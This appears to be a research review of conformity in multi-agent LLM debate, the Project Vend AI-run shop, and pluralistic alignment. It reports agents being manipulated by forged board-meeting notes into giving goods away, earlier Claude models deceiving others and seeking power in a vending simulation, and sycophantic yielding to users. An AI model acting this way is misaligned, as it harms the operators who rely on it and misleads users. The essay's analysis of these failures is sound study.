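The theorem is correct, but it assumes much of what it is supposed to explain. It gives every answer the same weight, however good the reasoning behind it. People who favour debate expect sound arguments to count for more than unsound ones, and if they did, beliefs would drift towards the truth. The theorem shows that debate needs this difference in weight to work. The experiments suggest that the models tested gave sound arguments little extra weight.

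Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found a similar result in a larger test of 23 newer open models from eleven families, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, so both methods generated nine answers. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on academic subjects and 5.7 on common sense. Compared with the vote, debate tied on the first two, scored 2.3 points lower on common sense and took 1.6 times as long.

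Ferreira and colleagues ran into a problem much like the one with Ministral. Long debates exceeded some models' context limits, and those models returned empty answers. In one comparison, debate trailed independent sampling by 1.84 points before this problem was corrected and by 0.06 afterwards. Debate's bad reputation may come partly from mistakes like this.

### Where debate helped

In the same experiments, debate changed about twice as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% in the first round to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat. The exchange improved on the initial vote, but using the same effort to collect more independent answers would have helped about as much. These results support holding one exchange at most.

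Wynn and colleagues' group with one agent of each model also gained 5.6 points on academic subjects and 3.4 on mathematics, probably because the strongest agent started in the minority and persuaded at least one of the others. The group finished at 63.4% and 90.2%. GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6% and 93.2%, so someone who knew which model was strongest would have done better to ask only that one.

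The case for debate is stronger when a user doesn't know which agent to trust. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) placed a hostile agent on the panel and found that panels of mixed models did better than panels from one family in every setting tested. Debate may also help more when agents have different information, since more samples from one agent can't supply facts that only another agent has. The experiments above gave all agents only the same question.

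### When disagreement survives

Two older models of human opinion show what a group needs for disagreement to last. In the DeGroot model, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including their own. If two agents start at 0 and 1 and give both opinions equal weight, they are both at 0.5 after one round and no longer disagree.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds stubbornness. Each agent keeps some weight, θ, on the opinion it started with:

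new opinion = (1 − θ) × average of current opinions + θ × starting opinion.

With θ at one half, the agent that started at 0 moves to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, and the other moves to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The average is still 0.5, so another round gives the same result, and the agents stay at 0.25 and 0.75. In this example the final gap always equals θ, so even a θ of 0.1 leaves them at 0.45 and 0.55.

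For disagreement to last, an agent's starting opinion has to keep its influence in every round. In the DeGroot model, an agent that gives most of the weight to its own current opinion still ends up agreeing with everyone else, only more slowly.

Anchoring also protects a group from errors that build up. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that language models distort opinions in consistent directions when putting them into words. If each round added 0.02 to every opinion, agents starting at 0.5 would reach 0.9 after twenty rounds without an anchor. With half the weight on the starting opinions, the average would never rise above 0.54. In the experiments, groups without anchors likewise drifted to a confident and wrong consensus, while anchored groups of the same models stayed close to where they should have been.

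Real language models fall between the two theories. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) fitted an equation of the Friedkin-Johnsen type to groups choosing cards. The agents' private first choices kept some influence, but the models followed their peers more closely than people did. Some of this anchoring may depend on whether an agent can see what it said before. In *Silent Dissent*, hiding the earlier answer of one small model, Qwen3.5 4B, increased its rate of giving in from 8% to 89%.

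### A threshold for biased consensus

Averaging works for opinions on a scale, but an agent that has to choose between two options can't choose 0.25 of one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, borrowed a model from the physics of magnets for such choices. Let m be the group's lean, which is 0 for an even split, 1 if everyone picks the first option and −1 if everyone picks the second. For a large group of identical agents, the lean in the next round is

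tanh[(c × m + b) / T].

Here c is the strength of conformity multiplied by the number of peers each agent can see, and b is the model's own bias towards one option. T is the sampling temperature; higher values make the model's choice of words more random. The value of tanh lies between −1 and 1, and for inputs near zero it roughly equals the input.

So if b is zero and the lean is small, each round multiplies the lean by about c/T. A group that starts split 55 to 45 has a lean of 0.1. With c/T at one half, the lean shrinks to 0.05, then to 0.025, and continues toward zero. With c/T at 2, it grows over five rounds to about 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, by which point the split is 97 to 3.

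The threshold is therefore c/T = 1. Above it, a slight bias is enough to decide which way the whole group goes. In a group of three or ten agents, chance makes the change at the threshold gradual rather than sharp.

Okawa tested eleven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, on choices that have no right answer, such as whether Jane or John should get a management task. Groups locked into a biased consensus at low temperatures, but much less so at high ones. The same happened in more realistic tasks. When GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios at low temperatures, a modest preference for American shares became a consensus within a round or two, and returns were lower.

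Low noise can also produce agreement without conformity. If c is zero, the formula reduces to tanh(b/T), which approaches 1 as T falls, because identical models with the same slight preference will all act on it. This matters for the GPT models because Okawa estimates their conformity to be below zero, so they should never cross the threshold. Growth in bias from one round to the next is better evidence of social influence than unanimity at the end.

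Noise is also an unreliable way to protect dissent. It keeps the answers spread out, but an agent that dissents by chance may change its answer in the next round. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 on factual questions, Qwen agents disagreed more in the first round but ended with the same level of consensus. Okawa's formula may explain this, since agents that see nine peers could be so far above the threshold that this much extra noise makes no difference.

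### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Mixing model families.** Different models make different mistakes, so a mixed team should be less likely to agree on a wrong answer. In Okawa's experiments, the lean of three-agent groups ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when all agents were the same model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, against 43% for single-model teams, but scored one point lower than a vote among nine independent answers from the same models. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams only occasionally beat the best single-model team. Mixing is therefore useful mainly for producing different answers to vote on. It doesn't stop agents from converging once they talk, and adding a weak model can do harm, as happened with the two Llamas and the Mistral.

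Giving agents different personas takes fewer resources than using different models, but the evidence for it is less favorable. Ferreira and colleagues gave agents characters such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Accuracy fell, and it fell most when the three characters were nearly the same, by 7.3 points on common sense. Playing any character seems to make small models less accurate. However, *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports steady gains as its designers added personas and different models, so the choice of personas probably matters.

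Hiding peers' answers completely turns debate into self-correction, which raised accuracy on MMLU-Hard by 6.0 points for Qwen and 3.3 for Ministral. Hiding most of them has a much smaller effect. When Qwen agents saw two peers' answers instead of nine, the rate at which they adopted the most common answer fell from 85.5% to 77.2% on MMLU-Hard and from 73.4% to 69.4% on GSM-Hard, and accuracy never exceeded that of self-correction.

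In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) found that agents defer to their peers far more often than they favour themselves. They proposed removing the labels that show an agent which answer is its own. Anonymity should reduce both habits, but it might also remove a useful reference point, given what happened to Qwen3.5 4B when it could no longer see its earlier answer.

**Telling agents to be independent.** Hao and colleagues told the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer to be independent. Harmful answer changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points when they gave it to agents that were right and at risk of giving in, but they needed the answer key to identify those agents.

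In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues tested an ideal way to protect correct answers by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in ordinary debate. Nobody has the answer key in practice, but for some questions a program that runs code or checks a proof could identify correct answers. The researchers also tested a realistic substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority. This raised the average after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, close to the result of a simple vote. However, protecting the majority's answer can also make it harder for dissenters to persuade the other agents.

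**Recording private answers first** lets a system vote on them and reveals disagreement that the discussion hides. Most of these experiments already collect an answer from each agent before the discussion starts. By voting on those answers instead, Wynn and colleagues' group of two Llamas and one Mistral would have scored about 8 points higher on two of the three tests. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents private beliefs and let them talk in groups where 80% privately opposed a view that seemed popular. Agents based on DeepSeek, Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS went along with the apparent majority more than 83% of the time, even when not told to fit in. When asked privately afterwards, agents across the eight models tested underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points.

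### Newer and stronger models

The rates vary too much between models for any single conformity figure to be useful. When Hao and colleagues repeated their test on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Both were harder to mislead than GPT-4o, although the questions were ones that had caught out GPT-4o in particular. A plausible wrong explanation persuaded DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 37% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 54%.

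Capability helps a model resist group pressure mostly when the question is easy for it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models on nine tasks. The six that could reliably solve the tasks alone gave in to a unanimous group 10% of the time, compared with 32% for people facing a unanimously wrong group in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which are the ones where someone would want a second opinion.

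Bertalanič and Fortuna's preliminary run with a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model suggests the opposite, since agents adopted the most common answer 95% of the time. That figure includes any agents that were right to do so. Ferreira and colleagues used only small models because the strongest ones already answer nearly all standard test questions correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. A fair test of the strongest models would need the same controls and questions they still get wrong.

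## An AI manager set over an AI shopkeeper: Project Vend

Agents in a debate share an objective, but the designers of Project Vend, a small shop that Anthropic let its own models run, gave two agents opposed duties. One served the customers and the other protected the profit margin, so that different agents would be responsible for generosity and discipline.

The shop began in 2025 as a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. A single agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Anthropic's employees soon talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. One of them questioned a 25% employee discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were employees.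 Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days, Anthropic reported that June.

Willison's blog post on this first phase, *Project Vend*, quotes Claudius's instructions: "Your task is to generate profits". But the agent also tended to grant whatever a customer asked for, and this tendency often overrode the instruction. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Andon's founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund explain that they added a second agent, prompted to always put profit first, to keep watch on Claudius.

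### What the manager could do

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, describes the second phase. The new agent, Seymour Cash, was the shop's CEO. It had a tool for setting Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel that Anthropic created for the agents, where they also discussed strategy.

In one message, Seymour required CEO approval for all financial decisions and ruled out any price with a margin under 50%. If margin means profit as a share of the price, an item that cost the shop $10 had to sell for at least $20. Seymour also compared the quarter's revenue so far, $2,649.20, with a target of $15,000, and miscalculated the gap by about $64.

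So the conflict was visible. Claudius could ask for an exception, Seymour could refuse it, and people could read the exchange afterwards.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. This approval rate doesn't prove that Seymour was lax, because Claudius may have stopped forwarding the worst requests once it had to convince a manager.

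The refunds are harder to excuse. Seymour tripled their number and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that both gave up all of the revenue, while a discount gives up only part of it.

Anthropic doesn't publish the counts behind these changes, so readers can't tell whether the shop became less generous overall. Suppose an item sells for $20 and the usual discount is 20%, or $4. A shop that gives 100 discounts and 10 refunds a month gives up $400 + $200 = $600. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the total rises to $80 + $600 = $680. But if the shop started with only 5 refunds, the total falls from $500 to $380. Some refunds are also owed, for example when an order never arrives, and the business was adding machines and customers during this period.

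The conflict seems to have moved from discounts to refunds and credits. The published rules limited prices and losses on sales, but none of them mentioned refunds or credits, and a refund comes after the sale and doesn't change the price. Seymour could therefore stay strict on discounts and still please customers with refunds or credits. A weekly limit on the total value of discounts, free items, refunds and credits would have covered all of these, though it might also have led the agents to refuse refunds that customers deserved.

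### How the two agents came to agree

In Latent Space, Backlund describes the usual pattern. Seymour would start out tough, Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. Their views would converge as they kept talking.

This resembles the conformity seen in debates, except that debating agents all see the same question. Here Claudius supplied the story about the customer, and Seymour often had only a general instruction to be strict to weigh against it. Nobody ran a version in which Seymour reconsidered alone, so the effects of persuasion and deference can't be separated.

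At night, when there were few customers, the agents sometimes talked until morning. In one exchange, Seymour celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work that had taken the business from "$0" to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents", and Claudius replied with even longer praise about eternal transcendence. Anthropic notes that this resembles an earlier finding about Claude models, which its researchers called a "spiritual bliss attractor state".

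Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives a more ordinary example, from a deployment where a CEO agent supervised two operations agents. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent promised a proposal within two hours and predicted more than $500 a month "with zero risk". The CEO repeated the prediction and called it an "empire transformation", but didn't ask where the $500 came from, which a manager in charge of profit should ask first.

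The same report found that no operations agent had tried to overrule or sidestep the CEO in months of operation. That is a kind of stability, since the agents accepted the hierarchy. But if this CEO was as accommodating as Seymour, its subordinates had little reason to bypass it.

### Why the manager helped so little

Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. In a company video, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a speaker suggests that having Claude as both CEO and store manager was "just too similar". For example, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large amount of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. (Many human managers would have missed this too.)

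The direct test would be to put another company's model in Seymour's job and change nothing else, but Anthropic doesn't report trying this. The shop's later history suggests that sharing a model isn't a sufficient explanation. According to Backlund, the two agents now run on a newer Sonnet model and have divided the work quite well. Seymour develops new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests and is less likely to quote low prices. They still share a model, but their duties are no longer so directly opposed.

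Their remaining trouble is coordination. Once, Seymour ordered Claudius not to buy something because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not read the message in time, and reported the purchase directly below the order. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed.

Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful makes them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Petersson thinks Seymour had the same tendency all along, despite its instructions, and that it emerged when the agents' own messages filled the context, the text a model can take into account at one time. This fits the refunds well. It also explains why a harsh prompt lost its effect gradually over a long conversation instead of failing at once.

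Still, such training doesn't stop a Claude model from pursuing money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models deceived others and sought power to maximise their balance in a simulated vending business. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Perhaps real people asking for favours bring out the helpfulness more than a simulation does.

The remaining explanation, weak procedures, has the most practical support. In the first phase, Claudius would quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date without checking either. In the second, Anthropic prompted it to research both before answering a product request, and the inventory system always showed what each item had cost. Prices rose and delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and says the pressure from the CEO "wasn't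 much help".

A checklist plausibly works better than a manager because the shopkeeper can influence the manager's opinion when it asks for approval, while the cost it looks up is the same however sympathetic the customer is. But Anthropic gives no separate figure for the effect of the checklists, so this ranking is a judgment by the people who ran the shop.

### The merchandise agent

Anthropic's other new agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls. Anthropic considers it more successful than Seymour, partly because the roles were clearly separate, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's charts show a margin of more than 40% on the stress balls and a loss of about 50% on the shop's branded hats.

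Clothius shows that dividing work between agents can help, but we can learn little from it about how to manage a conflict, because its job didn't require it to refuse anything Claudius wanted. Merchandise was also popular, and it became easier to make a profit on some of the tungsten cubes after Andon bought a laser machine to engrave them.

### What made the shop profitable

The shop lost a lot of money in April and May 2025 and made a steady weekly profit only from October, according to The Decoder's description of the chart. Seymour's message about third-quarter targets suggests that the manager was in place before October. In late August, Andon reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, including those in the deployment with a CEO, so a manager was not enough by itself to make a shop profitable.

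Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before October, and the shop adopted it at some point in the second phase. During the same months, Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts, and added machines in New York and London. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. This record is not enough to isolate a single cause for either the profit or the fall in discounts. A useful experiment would run two shops with the same model, tools and customers, and give only one a manager.

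### A forged board meeting

In November 2025, Anthropic let the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* try to break the system. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, Claudius at first worked alone, running on Sonnet 3.7, and dealt with nearly 70 journalists. They persuaded it to drop all prices to zero and buy a PlayStation 5, which it gave away, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

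After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour, who ended the free promotion. For a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Then Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, produced a forged document about the company's mission and fake notes from a board meeting. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval power and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, they discussed it, and Seymour accepted it, which made everything free again.

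Long got free snacks by convincing the agents that Seymour no longer had the authority to say no, without having to persuade Seymour that free snacks were good business. Something similar had happened in Anthropic's own office, when employees were voting on a name for the new CEO. Claudius mistook the vote for an election to the job and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Only the designers were supposed to be able to adjust the balance between generosity and profit, but any customer with a convincing enough message could adjust it too.

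### Andon's shops in 2026

Andon has since moved on to larger businesses. Each has a lead agent and sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). These roles are closer to Clothius's than to Seymour's, because they divide the tasks and don't set one agent against another.

Luna, the lead agent at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, runs on Claude models. It started in April with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit, and it is as lenient with staff as Claudius was with customers. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and excused all 27 late arrivals. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget remained by September. (Entrepreneur gives $62,000 as the loss,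 but may have confused it with the balance.) Leniency can explain only part of the drop, because running the AI alone cost about $20,000, roughly as much as the shop took in.

Luna also shows the limits of a written procedure. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon prompted it to search its memory for existing policies (News Anyway, *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores*, 2026). Claudius's checks worked better, probably because they were part of answering each product request, so it didn't have to remember that a rule existed.

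A newer model has not solved the problem. *CEO-Bench* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over a year in Andon's simulation. But Luna was running on the same model in July when it recorded "no issue" after an employee opened the real shop 91 minutes late.

At Andon's café in Stockholm, the manager Mona went wrong in the opposite direction. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that after some pastries went unsold in the summer, Mona stopped ordering any pastries or fresh food in order to eliminate waste. By November the only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and lunchtime customers were walking out. The objective of avoiding waste had displaced the sales it was meant to support. A second agent responsible for sales might have objected, but it would probably have needed its own figures, such as a count of customers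 who left without buying anything, to avoid being talked round as Seymour was.

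## An assistant for people who disagree: pluralistic alignment

Project Vend's two agents had the same principal, which wanted both generosity and discipline. A general-purpose assistant has a harder job, because one model may serve millions of people with different values. Pluralistic alignment means trying to design such systems without assuming that one set of values is correct.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three forms of pluralistic alignment in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A question from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, makes the differences clear: should the city expand its car-free streets? In their hypothetical city, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access for cars.

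### Showing the range of reasonable answers

The first form, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An assistant of this kind gives all the reasonable answers, so it would explain all three positions on car-free streets. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

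One way to build a pluralistic assistant is to sample several answers from a model and train it to combine them. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, uses separate models of different communities and another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce the range of views by itself.

Measuring it takes two numbers. Coverage is the share of reasonable views that a reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that are reasonable. Suppose the assistant presents broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and a ban on all private cars, which nobody in the city wants. It includes two of the three reasonable views, so its coverage is 2/3. Its validity is also 2/3, because one of the three views it presents is not reasonable. If only coverage were measured, a model could improve its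 score just by listing more views.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage using 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Each participant wrote their own view on three questions, rated how well the replies of eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with distinct viewpoints. A reply covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average. Only 69% of viewpoints were covered by at least one of the eight models.

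This measure gives rare and common views equal weight. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. A reply that covered the one held by 61% of participants and another held by 5% would score 0.33, or 0.66 if each viewpoint were weighted by its share of participants. The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted measure. Replies that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have averaged 0.52.

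That result is surprisingly poor, and the rating scale may partly explain it. Someone who reads a fair description of three positions, including their own, might say the reply represents them only partly. A reply that describes the debate well could therefore get a 3 from every rater and count as covering none of them.

Listing every view also risks false balance, where a fringe position appears to have as much support as the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. In the example, the assistant would tell the user that the answers have 50%, 30% and 20% support.

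### Steering to a chosen perspective

Steerable pluralism lets the user or the designer choose the perspective. If a user asks the assistant to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it should reason from that priority and would probably recommend exemptions.

Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model that changes its answer on request may not have understood the perspective. Suppose that 20% of the city's older residents want a broad expansion, 50% want exemptions and 30% want no change. By default, the model gives these answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. When a user tells it to answer as an older resident, it switches to 0%, 20% and 80%. Half the sum of the absolute differences, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The model responded strongly to the instruction but moved further from the residents' views because it followed a stereotype.

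Steering also requires that training has left the other perspectives intact. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. At first, the models could follow either side on request. The trained side quickly became the default, and with more training the models increasingly gave that side's answer even when told to take the other. The same happened with questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

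Most of these failures came with a loss of recognition: the models could no longer tell which answer expressed the other view. Cases where a model recognised the right answer but didn't give it were much rarer. Training the models on recognition alone restored much of their ability to switch sides and mostly preserved their default. So a developer can apparently give a model a default opinion without making it the only one available. (The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided. Companies usually combine many objectives, so the loss in deployed models may be smaller.)

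### Matching a population

A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If people asked it about car-free streets a thousand times, it would favour a broad expansion about 500 times, exemptions 300 times and no change 200 times. This is useful for simulating a survey but much less useful for advice, because each person who asks gets one view picked at random.

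The obvious test is to measure the distance between the model's answers and the population's, but this distance can be small even when the model leaves out a minority's answer. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. Averages can also mislead. If a city has two equally large districts, and 80% of one and 20% of the other want more car-free streets, a model that swaps the two figures will still match the citywide average of 50%.

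Ordinary training works against this form of pluralism. In a standard method of reinforcement learning, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger β lets training move the model further from its starting point. Suppose two answers start at 50% each, and one earns 0.1 more reward because slightly more raters liked it. With β at 10, that answer rises to 73%. With β at 50, it rises to 99.3%, and the minority's answer practically disappears, much as the weighted sum gave all ten units to A.

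Sorensen and colleagues found in 2024 that almost all the models they tested matched human survey answers less well after alignment training. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found the same for instruction-tuned models on every task it used. The training method it introduces did better than the untuned models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equalled them in 10 and did worse in one. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) leaves the model unchanged, generates perspectives for different demographic groups and combines them. Its answers diverged from human ones by 8.4% to 26.4% less than Modular Pluralism's. Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer specify how often each perspective should appear, then maximising reward within that limit. But *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried to train a model to match a distribution of human values,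 while many audit models for failing to.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that the loss of variety looks worse than it is, because alignment training removes unhelpful answers and produces longer replies, each covering what previously took several samples. If so, training has exchanged one form of pluralism for another, though the exchange seems incomplete. In three open-ended tasks, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) found that models covered less of the human range than a matched sample of people did, and clustered towards its centre.

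### One policy, two opposed groups

Pluralism is easier when an assistant only has to talk, because it can present both sides of the debate. If the city lets an AI agent control the bollards on Mill Street, the agent has to either raise them or lower them.

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single policy can satisfy groups with opposed moral judgments about the same case. A policy, in this sense, gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Each group judges every action either acceptable or unacceptable, and a policy is universally aligned if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. The smallest example has two groups and two actions:

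| | Close Mill Street to cars | Open it to cars |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Group 2 | unacceptable | acceptable |

The agent fails Group 2 if it always closes the street and Group 1 if it always opens it. If it tosses a coin, it may do something unacceptable to either group. Habib and colleagues exclude "degenerate" policies that succeed only by refusing to act. Refusing wouldn't help here anyway, since the bollards would stay either up or down.

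The proof's stated assumption, that one group accepts some action that another rejects, is too weak. Both groups might still accept a third option, such as closing the street to everyone except disabled drivers and deliveries, and an agent that always chose this option would be universally aligned. The impossibility holds only if no available action is acceptable to everyone, so it is worth looking for new options, as negotiators do, before concluding that a conflict has no solution.

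Each form of pluralism avoids the impossibility by dropping a different requirement. Under Overton pluralism, the assistant describes both positions without choosing between the actions, and both groups may accept the description as fair. Steerable pluralism drops the requirement for a single policy for everyone, so Group 1's assistant can argue for closing the street while Group 2's argues for opening it. Distributional pluralism drops the requirement that every action be acceptable to everyone and requires only that the actions occur in the right proportions.

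None of this settles what to do with the bollards. An Overton-pluralistic answer leaves them in place, and steering doesn't help because both groups use the same street. Matching the population means closing the street on some days and opening it on others, so each group will find the arrangement unacceptable part of the time.

However, the groups may care more about the average than about each day. Habib and colleagues have a softer version of the model in which each group scores every action from 0 to 1 and is satisfied if its expected score reaches a threshold. Suppose each group gives its preferred action 1 and any other action 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. If the agent divides its time equally between two groups' preferred actions, both groups average (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and are satisfied. If a third group wants the street for a market and the agent divides its time equally among the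 three actions, each group averages (1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.47, and none is satisfied.

Habib and colleagues attribute this universal failure to maximising welfare. But in this example the three scores add up to 1.4 whatever the agent does, so maximising their sum doesn't require equal shares. Always holding the market would produce the same total and satisfy one group completely. The failure comes from insisting on equal treatment at every point. The model leaves out fairness over time, so it doesn't address whether people would accept taking turns over a long series of decisions.

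### Disagreement lost to flattery

A model that can express every reasonable view can still show each user only one. If it praises car-free streets to a cyclist and criticizes them to a driver, its replies look balanced when taken together, but neither user has heard an objection to their own view. This tendency to agree with the user, called sycophancy, resembles conformity in debates, where models agree with their peers.

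Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that diverse outputs are therefore not enough, and that disagreement must stay visible in each conversation. They ask for three behaviours. Scoping means acknowledging that a view is partial or one of several. Signalling means naming the conflict between the user's view and other reasonable views or the evidence. Repair means changing position for a reason, such as a new argument, rather than because the user insists.

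Their Pluralistic Repair Score applies to replies that follow pressure from the user. Each of these replies scores

S × G × R.

S is 1 if the reply includes scoping and 0 if it doesn't, and G works the same way for signalling. R is 1 if the model keeps its position and justifies it, or revises it for a good reason. It is 0.5 if the model gives some new reason but mostly yields to pressure, and 0 if it simply gives in. The score for a conversation is the average over these replies.

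In their example, a user wants to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model explains that emergency money should be stable and easy to withdraw. The user calls this too cautious and asks for confirmation, and the model says that going ahead makes sense. The model's second reply scores 0. A test that only counted views would have counted both caution and encouragement in the conversation.

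Vishwarupe and colleagues ran 198 two-turn conversations of this kind with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Claude moved towards the user's view in 73% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81%. Independent coders judged only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's to be principled. The average repair score was 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o.

The repair scores are hard to trust. Claude's second replies included scoping in 11.6% of conversations, and a reply without scoping scores 0, so the average over all 198 conversations can't be higher than 0.116. A score of 0.21 is possible only if the average leaves out nearly half of the conversations, but Vishwarupe and colleagues don't report excluding any.

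The experiment also gave the models little opportunity for principled revision, because the users never offered new evidence. Coders counted ambiguous revisions as giving in, which may make principled revision look rarer than it was, although Vishwarupe and colleagues say this bias runs the other way. The user's claim was also broadly correct in a third of the prompts, so moving towards the user wasn't always a mistake. Despite these problems, the experiment still supports the simpler finding that both models often gave way to insistence alone.

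*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares models' replies with the opinions in about 1,200 Reddit discussions. When the prompt revealed what the user believed, the replies covered less of the range of opinion. Revealing the user's belief also affected how models judged other people's opinions. In discussions from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, GPT-4.1 correctly picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time when the prompt included a belief.

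Training can reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested models on disputes told from both sides, where a flattering model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. The model trained with the new method made this mistake less often than any other model tested, and it wrongly blamed both narrators about as often as it wrongly cleared both.

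### Agreeing on procedure without agreeing on values

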